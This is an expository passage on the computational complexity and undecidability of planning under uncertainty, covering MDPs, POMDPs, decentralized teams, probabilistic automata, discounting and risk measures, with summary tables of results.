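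Evaluating a policy can be hard even when the agent has no choices. Rintanen considers models with a single action, which carries out one step of a computation with polynomial memory. Rewards continue unless the computation rejects its input, so finding the average reward of the only possible policy is PSPACE-hard.

Planning is harder still when some variables are hidden. Rintanen shows that planning for average reward is NEXP-complete if the agent's action may depend only on its latest observation. NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The reduction walks through the clauses of a formula as before, but the formula now has exponentially many clauses, which a small circuit generates as needed.

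An agent with full memory may face an even harder problem. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) proves that deciding whether some plan is certain to reach a goal is complete for doubly exponential time, 2 to the power 2ᵖ with p polynomial in the input length. With a billion states, the agent might consider any of 2 to the power of a billion sets of states possible. The proof again relies on hiding what is being checked. The model stores one cell of an exponentially large memory, and because the agent does not know which cell, it must track all of them correctly.

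### Updating a belief

An agent that uses a compact model may have difficulty computing its beliefs, even before it starts to plan. Bayes' rule is easy to apply to a list of states, but a belief over thirty binary variables can require about a billion probabilities. A Bayesian network shortens the description by giving each variable a small table of its probabilities given the values of a few other variables. Gregory Cooper proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990) that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard.

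A small example shows why. Suppose fair coin flips set thirty hidden variables and one more variable, z. Let F be a logical formula about the thirty. The agent then learns that one of two things is true:

- z is true and the thirty variables satisfy F; or
- z is false and all thirty variables are true.

If N assignments satisfy F, the observation leaves N + 1 equally likely possibilities, and z is true in N of them. The correct probability of z is therefore N/(N + 1), which is 0 if no assignment satisfies F and at least 1/2 if any does.

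Suppose the agent must choose between a sure reward of 0.25 and a bet that pays 1 if z is true. To choose correctly, it must determine whether F is satisfiable, which is the standard NP-complete problem when the number of variables can grow. Maximizing expected utility is therefore NP-hard even for a single choice with no later decisions to plan for. Estimating the probability roughly doesn't avoid the difficulty, because any method that always came within 0.2 of the probability that z is true would also determine whether F is satisfiable.

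This hardness is conditional, however. An algorithm can go through the assignments one at a time and keep running totals, which takes little memory, so inference would be fast if P = PSPACE. The same holds for agents that consider only small plans. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) shows that the problems of testing and finding such plans belong to complexity classes that all lie inside PSPACE. Limiting plan size can therefore remove the proof that planning is slow without providing a fast algorithm.

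### Several agents with a common goal

Planning for a team can be provably hard even when the problem description lists every state and the run is short. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues study teams such as soccer-playing robots or the controllers of a power grid. At every step, each agent receives its own observation and chooses an action, and the next state and the shared reward depend on all the agents' actions. A planner may choose the policies jointly beforehand, but during the run each agent can act only on its own history.

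Bernstein and colleagues prove that the threshold problem for such teams is NEXP-complete when the horizon is smaller than the number of states. The problem is in NEXP because a joint policy, written out in full, is an exponentially long proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

The hardness proof uses a tiling problem. The input gives the side length of a square board, a set of tile types, and rules for which types may sit side by side or one above the other. The problem is to decide whether tiles of these types can fill the board under those rules, with a particular type in one corner. A side length of 2²⁰ takes only 21 binary digits to write, but the board has about a trillion squares.

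In the reduction, the process picks two squares at random and tells each agent the location of one of them. Each agent then names a tile type for its square without knowing the other agent's square. The team loses a point if the answers could not come from one valid tiling:

- for the same square, the two answers must match;
- for neighboring squares, they must obey the rules;
- for the special corner, both must name the required type.

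If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on it beforehand and never lose a point. If none exists, their answers will fail the check for at least one pair of squares. That pair has a positive probability of being chosen, so their expected reward is below zero.

The process cannot store both locations in full, because a separate state for every pair of squares would make the list of states exponentially long. Instead, it stores one randomly chosen bit of each location. After the agents have named their tiles, they must repeat their locations bit by bit. A small automaton uses these bits to determine whether the squares are identical, adjacent or neither. Neither agent knows which of its bits the process has stored, so any false report risks a penalty. For the board with a trillion squares, the whole run takes 84 steps.

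The method resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Suppose tile 0 may have only tile 1 to its right, tile 1 only tile 2, and tile 2 nothing, with no vertical restrictions. A board four squares wide then has no valid tiling. A single agent that heard both questions could pass every test by answering 0 and 1 for horizontal neighbors and 0 to both questions otherwise. Two separated agents each hear only their own question, so they need one answer for each square that works with all its neighbors.

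The problem is therefore as hard with two agents as with any larger fixed number, since adding idle agents does not make it easier and the upper bound covers any fixed number. The result holds even when the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state, as they do in the construction. If the agents could share their observations at every step, the team would face an ordinary MDP, which backward induction solves in polynomial time.

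### Which kinds of difficulty can disappear

The table groups these problems by the assumption that would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. "Compact" means that the input describes states using variables instead of listing each state.

| Exact problem | Complexity | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, hidden states, polynomial horizon | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Compact MDP, polynomial horizon | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
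| Updating a belief in a compact model | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Compact MDP, long horizon or average reward | EXP-complete | None |
| Compact POMDP, average reward, action based on latest observation | NEXP-complete | None |
| Two or more agents with separate observations, short horizon | NEXP-complete | None |
| Compact planning with hidden states and certain success | Complete for doubly exponential time | None |

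An assumption can turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did when *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) announced its refutation. Other problems are considered hard only because nobody has found a fast algorithm. Stochastic mean-payoff games were a long-standing example. Two players and chance move a token around a graph, each controlling certain positions, and every move carries a reward. One player tries to maximize the long-run average reward and the other to minimize it, and both have perfect information. With only one player, the game is an MDP and can be solved in polynomial time. With two, the fastest known randomized algorithm was still subexponential rather than polynomial as of July 2026, when *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) gave a sharper analysis.

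*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a catalogue of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for these games. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives a running time of 2 to the power O((log L)²), where L is the input length. Ignoring constants, an input of length 1,000 gives an exponent of about 100, compared with 1,000 for a running time of 2 to the power L.

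Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, independently reached quasipolynomial time for a closely related class of games. The correct values of all positions are the ones that a step of backward induction leaves unchanged. Repeating that step may approach them exponentially slowly when the discount factor is very close to 1. Their algorithm instead encloses the values in a cube with one dimension per position. In each round, it finds which of the two opposite faces in every dimension it can move inward without excluding the correct values, then moves those faces to shorten every side by an eighth. A hundred rounds shrink the sides to less than two millionths of their original length.

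In November, Lu and colleagues solved games with a fixed number of chance positions in polynomial time, which includes all games without chance. By 28 November, Kalai (2026) had listed a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games in which both players see everything, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

None of this contradicts a hardness theorem, because nobody had proved that these games were hard. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that none of the October results brings P versus NP closer to a solution. The new algorithms are fast relative to the number of positions, but the formula game in Rintanen's proof has exponentially many positions, so they would still take time exponential in the length of the formula. No future algorithm can solve that game in polynomial time, because P differs from EXP.

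## How an infinite horizon makes planning undecidable

Every exact problem in the table above has an algorithm that solves it, though the algorithm may need doubly exponential time. When states are hidden and the number of steps is unlimited, there may be no such algorithm. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), extends the result to a broad class of problems in which the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and acts over an infinite or indefinite horizon. It answers a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis raised in 1987.

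A limit on the number of steps makes the list of plans finite, so a planner can evaluate them all. Without a limit, a planner can still try plans in order of length, and if one exceeds the threshold, the search will find it. If none does, the search runs forever, and the failure of every plan so far does not show that longer plans will fail too. The proof shows that no method can recognize all the cases in which no plan exceeds the threshold, although a cleverer method might recognize some of them without searching.

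### Plans as words

The proof uses only agents that observe nothing. Such an agent's plan is a fixed sequence of actions, which makes the POMDP equivalent to a much older model, the probabilistic finite automaton. This automaton has a finite set of states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter has its own table of transition probabilities, and the automaton accepts the word if the last letter leaves it in an accepting state. If the letters are actions and the accepting states are the goal, a word is a plan, and its acceptance probability is the plan's chance of success. A "stop" action can end the plan by leading from accepting states to a permanent goal state and from all other states to a dead end. Choosing actions at random doesn't help the agent, because a random mixture of words succeeds no more often than its best word.

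The emptiness problem is to decide whether a probabilistic finite automaton accepts some word with a probability above a given threshold. No algorithm solves it, and *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) traces the history of the proofs. Most of the literature credits a 1971 book by Azaria Paz, but Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published the first proof in 1969, and Paz acknowledged them. In *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*, Condon and Lipton (1989) found an independent proof that also rules out approximation.

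### Unlimited memory in two states

An automaton with a fixed number of states might seem too simple to pose an unsolvable problem. But its probabilities can store any amount of information, even with only two states. Let x be the probability that the automaton is in the second state, and suppose there are two actions:

- Action 0 moves the automaton from the second state to the first with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing, so x becomes x/2.
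- Action 1 moves it from the first state to the second with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing, so x becomes (1 + x)/2.

Starting from x = 0, the word 1, 0, 1 changes x to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. The word 1, 1, 0 changes x to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary. Each action shifts the existing digits one place to the right and writes its own digit in front, so the digits of x list the whole history, newest action first.

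When x starts at 0, an opening 0 leaves it there, so the words "1" and "0, 1" both lead to 0.5. Starting from x = 1/2 keeps a 1 after all the digits added later, so every word gives a different number. After 20 actions, the agent may hold any of about a million beliefs, compared with at most 41 in the tiger problem.

Nobody can read these digits off a single run, because the automaton is always in one of its two states. The digits affect only the chance of success, but the agent has to maximize that chance.

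Nasu and Honda use the digits to encode Post's correspondence problem, a standard undecidable problem. The problem is to decide, given a list of pairs of strings, whether some sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, spells the same string on both sides. For the pairs (0, 01) and (11, 1), the answer is yes, because the first pair followed by the second spells 011 on both sides.

In the planning version, each action stands for a pair. It feeds the pair's first string into one two-state automaton and its second string into another. Let φ and ψ be the probabilities that these automata end in their second states. At the start, chance selects one of three tests:

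- With probability 1/2, both automata run, and the agent succeeds if both end in their second states.
- With probability 1/4, two independent copies of the first automaton run, and the agent succeeds unless both end in their second states.
- With probability 1/4, two copies of the second automaton run under the same rule.

The overall chance of success is

½φψ + ¼(1 − φ²) + ¼(1 − ψ²) = ½ − ¼(φ − ψ)².

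A plan's value is 1/2 if its two strings match and lower otherwise. Some plan that uses at least one pair therefore reaches 1/2 exactly when the Post correspondence problem has a solution. No algorithm can decide that problem for every list of pairs, so none can always decide whether such a plan exists.

The emptiness problem is undecidable even for automata with very few states. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote 2024) constructs an automaton with seven states and fixed transition probabilities. Only the starting distribution varies, yet no algorithm can determine from it whether some word has an acceptance probability above 1/7. Volker Claus proved in 1981 that the problem is decidable for automata with two states. The two-state example shows how an automaton can store a history, but comparing two histories takes more states.

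This proof, like the reduction from quantified formulas, leaves too small a gap to establish anything about near-optimal planning. If φ and ψ differ by 2⁻²⁰, the success probability is only about 2 parts in 10 trillion below 1/2.

### Writing a computation as a plan

Condon and Lipton's proof separates the cases widely. It starts from a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a finite program and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step, the machine checks which counters are zero, changes each by at most 1, and moves to another line of its program. Two counters are enough to imitate any computer, because one can store several numbers a, b, c as the single number 2ᵃ · 3ᵇ · 5ᶜ while the other is used to multiply and divide it. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it halts when both counters start at zero.

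A plan can spell out a record of the machine's computation. For each step, the agent writes as many 0s as the first counter holds, as many 1s as the second holds, and a letter for the current line of the program. Suppose a machine starts at line p, adds 1 to the first counter, moves to line q, adds 1 to both counters and halts at line h. Its record is

p, 0q, 001h.

An automaton with a fixed number of states can check most of the record without randomness, including its format, its starting and halting lines, and whether each line follows from the one before, apart from the counter values. It cannot reliably check that each counter changes by the right amount, because counters can grow without limit and the automaton can only count up to a fixed number. An agent could exploit this by writing a record in which a counter jumps from 1 to 13, if that helped it reach the halting line.

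### Catching a false step with coin flips

To catch such jumps, the automaton compares the lengths of two blocks of symbols, i and j, using four fair coins. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this game in 1981. The automaton flips the coins as it reads the blocks:

| Coin | Flips | If i = j = 16 | If i = 10 and j = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 per symbol in the first block | 32 | 20 |
| Orange | 2 per symbol in the second block | 32 | 44 |
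| Blue | 1 per symbol in either block | 32 | 32 |
| Green | 1 per symbol in either block | 32 | 32 |

A coin is lucky if it comes up heads every time. The verdict is "different" if red or orange is lucky and neither blue nor green is, and "same" if blue or green is lucky and neither red nor orange is. In all other cases, which are by far the most common, there is no verdict.

When the blocks are equal, every coin gets the same number of flips, so the two verdicts are equally likely. When the blocks differ, the coin tied to the shorter block gets fewer flips than blue or green, so it is much more likely to be lucky. For blocks of 10 and 22, red is lucky about once in a million runs (2⁻²⁰), while blue or green is lucky at most about once in two billion (2⁻³¹). "Different" is therefore at least 2,048 (2¹¹) times as likely as "same".

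The advantage would be too small if the lengths differed by only 1 or 2, so the automaton also tracks their difference modulo 12. If the difference is not a multiple of 12, the automaton immediately outputs "different". Unequal blocks that pass this check differ in length by at least 12, which guarantees the factor of 2,048.

The test takes little memory because the automaton stores only which coins have shown tails, the running difference modulo 12, and its place in the format. Rote implemented the whole test with 173 states. The same test can check that a counter rose or fell by 1 if the automaton skips one symbol in the longer block. It also works for a counter at zero if the automaton counts one extra symbol in both blocks.

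Each step of a record requires one test per counter. The automaton judges the whole record "correct" if every test gives "same" and "incorrect" if every test gives "different". Otherwise it gives no verdict. If every step is true, the two verdicts are equally likely. If at least one step is false, "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct", because a test of the false step favors "different" over "same" by at least that factor and no other test is more likely to give "same". Only a few tests overlap, so a fixed number of states is enough for records of any length.

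### How repetition widens the gap

A single record almost never produces a verdict, so the agent has to write it out many times. Under the automaton's rule, the agent succeeds at the first "correct" verdict but fails if ten "incorrect" verdicts come before it. The agent also fails if a record breaks the format or if the plan ends before a "correct" verdict.

If the machine halts, the agent can keep repeating the true record. The probability of ten "incorrect" verdicts in a row is then 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The agent can also make the chance of running out of copies too early arbitrarily small, so some plan succeeds with probability above 0.99.

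If the machine never halts, no true record of a halting computation exists. The agent may write a different false record each time, but the automaton tests every copy separately. Each verdict is "incorrect" with probability at least 2,048/2,049, so the first ten are all "incorrect" with probability at least 0.995, unless the plan fails sooner. So no plan can succeed with probability above 0.01.

Freivalds studied automata that could move back and forth over a word, but an agent cannot return to actions it has already taken. Condon and Lipton realized that a word could repeat the same text instead of being reread, as long as the automaton checked every repetition for errors.

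The number of copies is finite but enormous. Rote estimates it at roughly 5 · 4^(m²) for a computation of m steps. Ten steps would take about 8 × 10⁶⁰ copies, far more than any physical agent could write out. This doesn't matter with an infinite horizon, which allows any finite number of steps.

### Why approximation fails too

Suppose an algorithm could estimate the best achievable success probability of every POMDP to within 0.4. Its estimate would be above 0.59 for an automaton built from a machine that halts and at most 0.41 for one built from a machine that never halts. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

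Changing two numbers in the construction widens the gap further. If the agent fails after 20 "incorrect" verdicts instead of 10, and the automaton tracks differences modulo 32 instead of 12, the best plan for a halting machine fails only about once in a million runs. For a machine that never halts, every plan succeeds less than once in 100 million. The gap can be made as close to 1 as desired, so no algorithm can guarantee an error of less than 1/2. A program that always answers "1/2" guarantees an error of at most 1/2 without any planning.

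*Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) defines a version of the threshold problem in which any answer counts as correct if the true value lies within ε of the threshold. This more lenient version is also undecidable for agents without observations.

As before, adding an initial option to take a sure reward extends the result to an agent that only has to choose its next action. If the sure reward is 0.5 and the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the wrong choice lowers expected reward by at least 0.49, and no algorithm makes the right choice for every machine.

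Even small automata can have large gaps. In 2010, Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj found a construction that turns a tiny gap into a large one and slightly more than doubles the number of states. Rote applies it to a small automaton to obtain a family of automata, each with 15 states and six actions. For each member of the family, either there are plans with success probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, or every plan's success probability stays below a chosen small bound. No algorithm can determine which case holds for every member.

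The argument against approximation works only if the objective is undiscounted, so that the agent loses nothing by reaching its goal after 10⁶⁰ steps instead of ten. Madani and colleagues (2003) therefore limit their result on approximation to undiscounted objectives.

### What remains solvable

Undecidability, like hardness, is a property of a family of problems, not of any single POMDP. A good plan for a given problem may be easy to find. If a machine halts after three steps, anyone can run it, copy down the record and repeat it. A machine that only adds 1 to a counter and starts again clearly never halts, so the agent should take the sure reward.

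No single method answers correctly for every POMDP. A method that did could settle every mathematical conjecture whose counterexamples a computer can recognize, because a machine can search for a counterexample and halt when it finds one.

Some natural families of POMDPs avoid this difficulty. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study problems in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so an agent that learns the state once never loses track of it. They give an algorithm that approximates, to any desired precision, the highest probability of reaching a goal in these problems.

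The family includes a version of the tiger problem that ends when the agent opens a door. The tiger stays put while the agent listens, so information accumulates. Suppose the only goal is to find the prize, with no penalty for listening. An agent that waits until it has heard the tiger five more times on one side than on the other then opens the correct door with probability 0.9998, and a larger lead brings the probability closer to 1. In the two-state automaton, by contrast, an agent that knew the state would become uncertain again whenever an action moved the automaton at random, because no observation would reveal the new state.

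The algorithm explores the beliefs the agent can reach and maintains a lower and an upper bound on the best success probability. In any POMDP, trying longer and longer plans raises the lower bound toward the true value. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that in their family the upper bound also converges to the true value. No algorithm can compute an upper bound that converges in every POMDP, because together with the lower bound it would give the approximation that Madani and colleagues proved impossible.

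## Which long-run criteria stay undecidable and what discounting changes

In the undecidable problems above, delay does not reduce the agent's utility. Some other ways of valuing a long run make planning possible for an algorithm.

The threshold problem also has a weak version, deciding whether the best value is at least v, and a strict version, deciding whether it is above v. The difference hardly matters over a finite horizon, because two different values can't be arbitrarily close together as they can over an infinite horizon.

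### Goals, total reward and average reward

The undecidability result for reaching a goal also applies to two other undiscounted criteria, expected total reward and expected long-run average reward. If the agent receives 1 when it enters the goal and nothing at any other time, its expected total reward is the probability of reaching the goal. If it instead receives 1 at every step it spends in the goal, which it never leaves, its long-run average reward is 1 in every run that reaches the goal, however late, and 0 in every other run, so the expected average is also this probability.

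Latha and colleagues use these translations to prove that both versions of the threshold problem are undecidable for total reward and for average reward. Approximation is also undecidable, because the translations preserve the wide gap between halting and non-halting machines.

A cost for every step makes total reward easier to handle, because a long delay then adds a large cost. Fijalkow and colleagues point to a search algorithm that is guaranteed to converge when minimizing the expected cost of reaching a goal, provided all costs are positive. This objective differs from maximizing the probability of reaching the goal.

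### Simple policies that no algorithm can find

No algorithm can approximate the best average reward in every POMDP, but Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) prove in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* that for every POMDP and every margin ε, some policy with finite memory is within ε of the best. Such a policy has a fixed number of memory states, an action for each, and a rule for updating the memory after each action and observation. If the agent observes nothing, a sequence of actions that eventually repeats is enough.

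The agent can't always store its exact belief, because the probabilities may need more and more digits. Remembering only which states are possible isn't enough either. In one of the paper's examples, the world alternates between two states, and the agent observes nothing. Action a earns 1 in state 1, action b earns 1 in state 2, and the wrong action earns 0. The agent initially assigns probability 1/4 to state 1 and 3/4 to state 2. Both states are possible at every step, so an agent that remembers only this must choose the same way every time and averages 1/2 per step. An agent that alternates b, a, b, a is right with probability 3/4 at every step.

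The proof generalizes this trick. From its initial belief, the agent can get close to a belief from which some policy's average reward in each run depends only on the hidden state in which that policy started. The agent groups the possible starting states by this average and, for each group, remembers which states a run could have reached by now. The sets for different groups never overlap, so with n states and r groups there are at most (r + 1)ⁿ combinations. The agent acts in long blocks and can reuse the same instructions when a combination recurs at the start of a block.

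An agent may need to remember more than recent events to act well. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a POMDP in which an initial signal tells the agent which of two subsystems it is in. The two require different behavior, but arbitrarily long sequences of actions and signals can be identical in both. An agent that remembers only a fixed number of recent steps can therefore get at most 1/2, while the best value is 5/6.

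Because good finite-memory policies exist, a planner can search for them. A finite-memory policy turns the POMDP into a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left, whose average reward can be found by solving a system of linear equations. The planner can therefore evaluate all policies with one memory state, then two, then three, and keep the best value found. This value is a lower bound that eventually comes within any given margin of the true value. However, the search cannot establish when the bound is close enough, because a policy with a billion memory states might still be much better than every policy tried.

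No algorithm can compute, from the POMDP and ε, how much memory a policy needs to come within ε of the optimal value. If one could, a planner could evaluate all policies up to that size and approximate that value, which is impossible. The memory needed therefore grows faster than any computable function of the problem's size. In the construction from a halting machine, a good policy repeats the record of the machine's whole computation, whose length no algorithm can bound in advance.

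Chatterjee and colleagues state the result for the case where the planner knows that the value is either at least x + ε or at most x − ε. The search halts if the value is at least x + ε and otherwise runs forever. Deciding which bound holds is exactly as hard as the halting problem.

Average reward can be approximated in one special case, where the agent wants to avoid certain bad states forever and earns 1 per step until it enters one and 0 from then on. Its average is 1 if it stays safe and 0 otherwise, so the search through finite-memory policies again gives a lower bound that converges to the true value. The best probability of staying safe for n steps is an upper bound, and it falls toward the true value as n grows. If the agent instead wants to reach a goal, the best probability of reaching it within n steps is only another lower bound.

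### What discounting changes

A discount factor below 1 limits how much the distant future can matter. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. All rewards after step N are together worth at most

γ^N + γ^(N+1) + γ^(N+2) + … = γ^N / (1 − γ) = 20 · 0.95^N.

For N = 149, this is about 0.0096. A planner that accepts a margin of 0.01 can therefore ignore everything after step 149 and solve a finite-horizon problem by backward induction over beliefs. Each further decimal digit of precision takes about 45 more steps. For the same margin, a more patient agent needs 917 steps if γ is 0.99 and 11,508 if γ is 0.999.

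Discounting weakens the halting construction because the construction depends on rewards that arrive extremely late. At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward after 10⁶⁰ steps is multiplied by about 10 to the power −2 × 10⁵⁸. A POMDP built from a halting machine and one built from a machine that never halts may then have values that differ by less than the allowed approximation error.

An agent that follows one 149-step plan and then acts arbitrarily loses less than 0.01. If it instead replans at every step and carries out only the first action of each plan, the losses can add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) = 20 times the loss from a single choice. Planning 207 steps ahead each time keeps the total below 0.01.

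Computable does not mean fast. With 3 actions and 2 observations per step, there are about 10¹¹⁶ possible histories after 149 steps.

Average reward is also difficult to compute because it is a limit of discounted values with no computable rate of convergence in general. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the best discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the best average reward. An algorithm can approximate this product for any γ below 1, but no algorithm can determine in general how close γ must be to 1 for the product to be within a given margin of the best average reward.

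### Why exact discounted planning is still undecidable

With rewards between 0 and 1, planning for N steps gives a lower bound on the discounted value, and adding γ^N/(1 − γ) gives an upper bound. If the value is above the threshold v, the lower bound eventually exceeds v. If the value is below v, the upper bound eventually falls below v. In both cases, increasing N eventually shows which side of v the value is on. If the value is exactly v, the bounds converge to v, but no finite N is enough to tell whether the value equals v or differs from it by less than the remaining gap.

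That this method fails does not prove that every method fails, but a short reduction does. It uses the undecidable question of whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. The agent chooses letters one at a time and observes nothing. At any step it may stop, and it then receives 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and −1 if it isn't. If the agent stops after n letters with acceptance probability p, its expected discounted reward is

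γⁿ · [p − (1 − p)] = γⁿ · (2p − 1).

Discounting shrinks this number but cannot change its sign. An agent that never stops gets 0. The best value is therefore above 0 exactly when some word has an acceptance probability above 1/2, and no algorithm can decide that for every automaton.

The reduction covers only the strict question of whether the value is greater than 0. The value is always at least 0, because the agent can choose never to stop, so the answer to the weak question is always yes. Latha and colleagues credit the 2003 paper by Madani, Hanks and Condon with proving the strict version undecidable for expected discounted reward, and list the weak version as an open problem.

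No algorithm always finds a best action under discounting either, even though an agent that only has to choose its next action can pick either option in a tie. Take a program that may output "left", output "right" or run forever. Condon and Lipton's construction, with the rewards for stopping just described, gives two POMDPs, one labelled "left" and the other "right". Each is worth more than 0 if the program outputs its label, and 0 otherwise. The agent's first action is to choose between them.

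Suppose some algorithm always found a best first action. A program could run this algorithm on the choice built from the program's own text, then output the opposite of the algorithm's answer. If the algorithm chose left, the program would output "right", so the right POMDP would be worth more than 0 and the left one would be worth 0. The algorithm's choice would be wrong, and the same happens if it chooses right, so no such algorithm exists.

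The mistake may barely reduce the agent's expected utility, since the missed reward can be as heavily discounted as in the example with 10⁶⁰ steps. Under discounting, an algorithm can always find an action whose value is within any chosen positive margin of the best, so undecidability affects only exact maximization.

### Discounting and aversion to risk

Latha and colleagues prove a similar result for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, without relying on ties between gains and losses. For every rational α and γ between 0 and 1, no algorithm can decide whether some policy gives the discounted reward a CVaR above 0.

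The proof gives the agent a reward of 1 when it enters the goal and nothing at other times. The discounted total is then positive in every run that reaches the goal, however late. Take α = 1/2, and suppose the agent reaches the goal at step t with probability 0.6 and otherwise never does. The worst half of the outcomes consists of failures with probability 0.4 and successes with probability 0.1, so the CVaR is 0.2 · γ^(t−1), which is positive. If the probability of success is only 0.4, the worst half consists entirely of failures, and the CVaR is 0.

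The CVaR is above 0 exactly when the agent reaches the goal with probability above 1 − α. This condition does not depend on the discount factor, so deciding whether the agent can meet it is the undecidable problem of reaching a goal without discounting.

The theorem holds even for ordinary POMDPs in which the agent observes nothing. It therefore also holds for robust POMDPs, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within given limits, and for two-player partially observable games, since both models are more general. It does not cover MDPs, and it concerns only the strict version of the threshold problem. The weak version is open for CVaR, and both versions are open for mean-variance and entropic risk with discounting.

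All these measures can still be approximated. Cutting off the run after N steps changes the CVaR and the entropic risk by at most the largest amount it can change the total reward in any run. For mean-variance, the change can be up to 1 + 4λM times that amount, where λ is the weight on the variance and M is the largest possible discounted total. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.95 and λ = 1, this factor is 81, and keeping the error within 0.01 takes 234 steps instead of 149.

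### Reaching a goal with probability 1

Planning becomes decidable, even without discounting, when the policy must reach its goal with probability 1. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) notes in its survey of earlier results that deciding whether such a policy exists is EXP-complete.

The exact probabilities in the agent's belief don't matter here, because a failure with any positive probability is enough to break the guarantee. The planner only needs to know which sets of states the agent may consider possible, and 10 states give just 1,023 such sets. It can start with all of them and repeat two deletions:

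- Delete a set if, from some state in it, the remaining actions cannot lead to the goal.
- Forbid an action in a set if it might lead to a deleted set.

This ends after finitely many rounds. If the agent's initial set remains, the agent can choose at random among the actions still allowed. Its chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps is then always at least some fixed positive value, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. If the initial set has been removed, no policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

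In the tiger problem that ends when the agent opens a door, listening longer brings the chance of success as close to 1 as desired, but never to 1, because no number of listens rules out either door. It is undecidable in general whether an agent in a given POMDP can bring its chance of success arbitrarily close to 1.

Requirements about the whole infinite run can be harder than reaching a goal. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, ask whether an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 can achieve an average reward of 1 with probability 1. This question is EXP-complete for agents with finite memory. If any finite-memory policy works, then so does one with at most 2^(3S + A) memory states, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 5 states and 2 actions, this bound is 131,072 memory states.

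The same question is undecidable if the policy may use infinite memory. Unlike an agent with finite memory, an agent with infinite memory can keep lowering its error rate by using longer and more reliable plans, so that errors become rare enough not to affect the average. Whether such plans exist depends on whether the agent can get arbitrarily close to certainty, which is again undecidable. If the average only has to exceed 1/2, the problem is undecidable even for agents with finite memory.

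### Restrictions that make approximation possible

For undiscounted goals, an algorithm can still approximate the best probability of success if uncertainty about the state is limited in certain ways. Asadi and colleagues study revealing POMDPs, where each time the world enters a state, there is a positive probability that the agent receives a signal that identifies it. For example, a robot's wheels might slip unpredictably, but at each step it has a 10% chance of getting an exact position fix. The chance that it goes 50 steps without a fix is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

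Asadi and colleagues prove that exponential time is enough to approximate the best success probability in this class. They first add a final check that reveals whether the agent has reached the goal. They then call an action reliable if taking it does not lower the best expected chance of success. Some action is always reliable, but an agent could keep taking reliable actions, such as waiting, without making progress. Choosing at random among them avoids this, because the agent then has at least a fixed chance, within a fixed number of steps, of learning that it has reached the goal or can no longer do so. This gives a computable limit on how far the planner must look ahead, which general POMDPs lack.

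A best policy also exists for every revealing POMDP, so if an agent can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some policy succeeds with probability 1. The tiger problem is not revealing, because listening never shows for certain which door hides the tiger.

A second such class is the posterior-deterministic POMDPs of Fijalkow and colleagues, where the current state, action and observation determine the next state. The slipping robot does not belong to this class because it can't detect wheel slips between position fixes. One problem that does belong is treating a patient who has one of several diseases. The doctor sees the symptoms, which change at random, but not the disease, which stays the same.

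In this class, the set of states the agent considers possible never grows in size. Fijalkow and colleagues analyze what happens when the agent stays within a collection of such sets indefinitely. If some of the remaining states produce different observations, the agent can learn to tell them apart with any desired confidence. Otherwise, it can reach only finitely many beliefs while it stays there. The planner can handle both cases, so its upper bound converges. The running time may be triply exponential, meaning 2 to the power 2 to the power 2ᵖ, with p polynomial in the input length.

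The table gives the results for POMDPs without such restrictions.

| Criterion | Exact threshold problem | Approximation to any margin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching a goal | Undecidable | Impossible |
| Total reward | Undecidable | Impossible |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable | Impossible, though near-optimal finite-memory policies exist |
| Expected discounted reward | Strict version undecidable, weak version open | Computable |
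| CVaR of discounted reward | Strict version undecidable, weak version open | Computable |
| Mean-variance or entropic risk of discounted reward | Open | Computable |
| Reaching a goal with probability 1 | Decidable, EXP-complete | Does not apply to a yes-or-no criterion |

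## When near-optimal planning is hard and when it is fast

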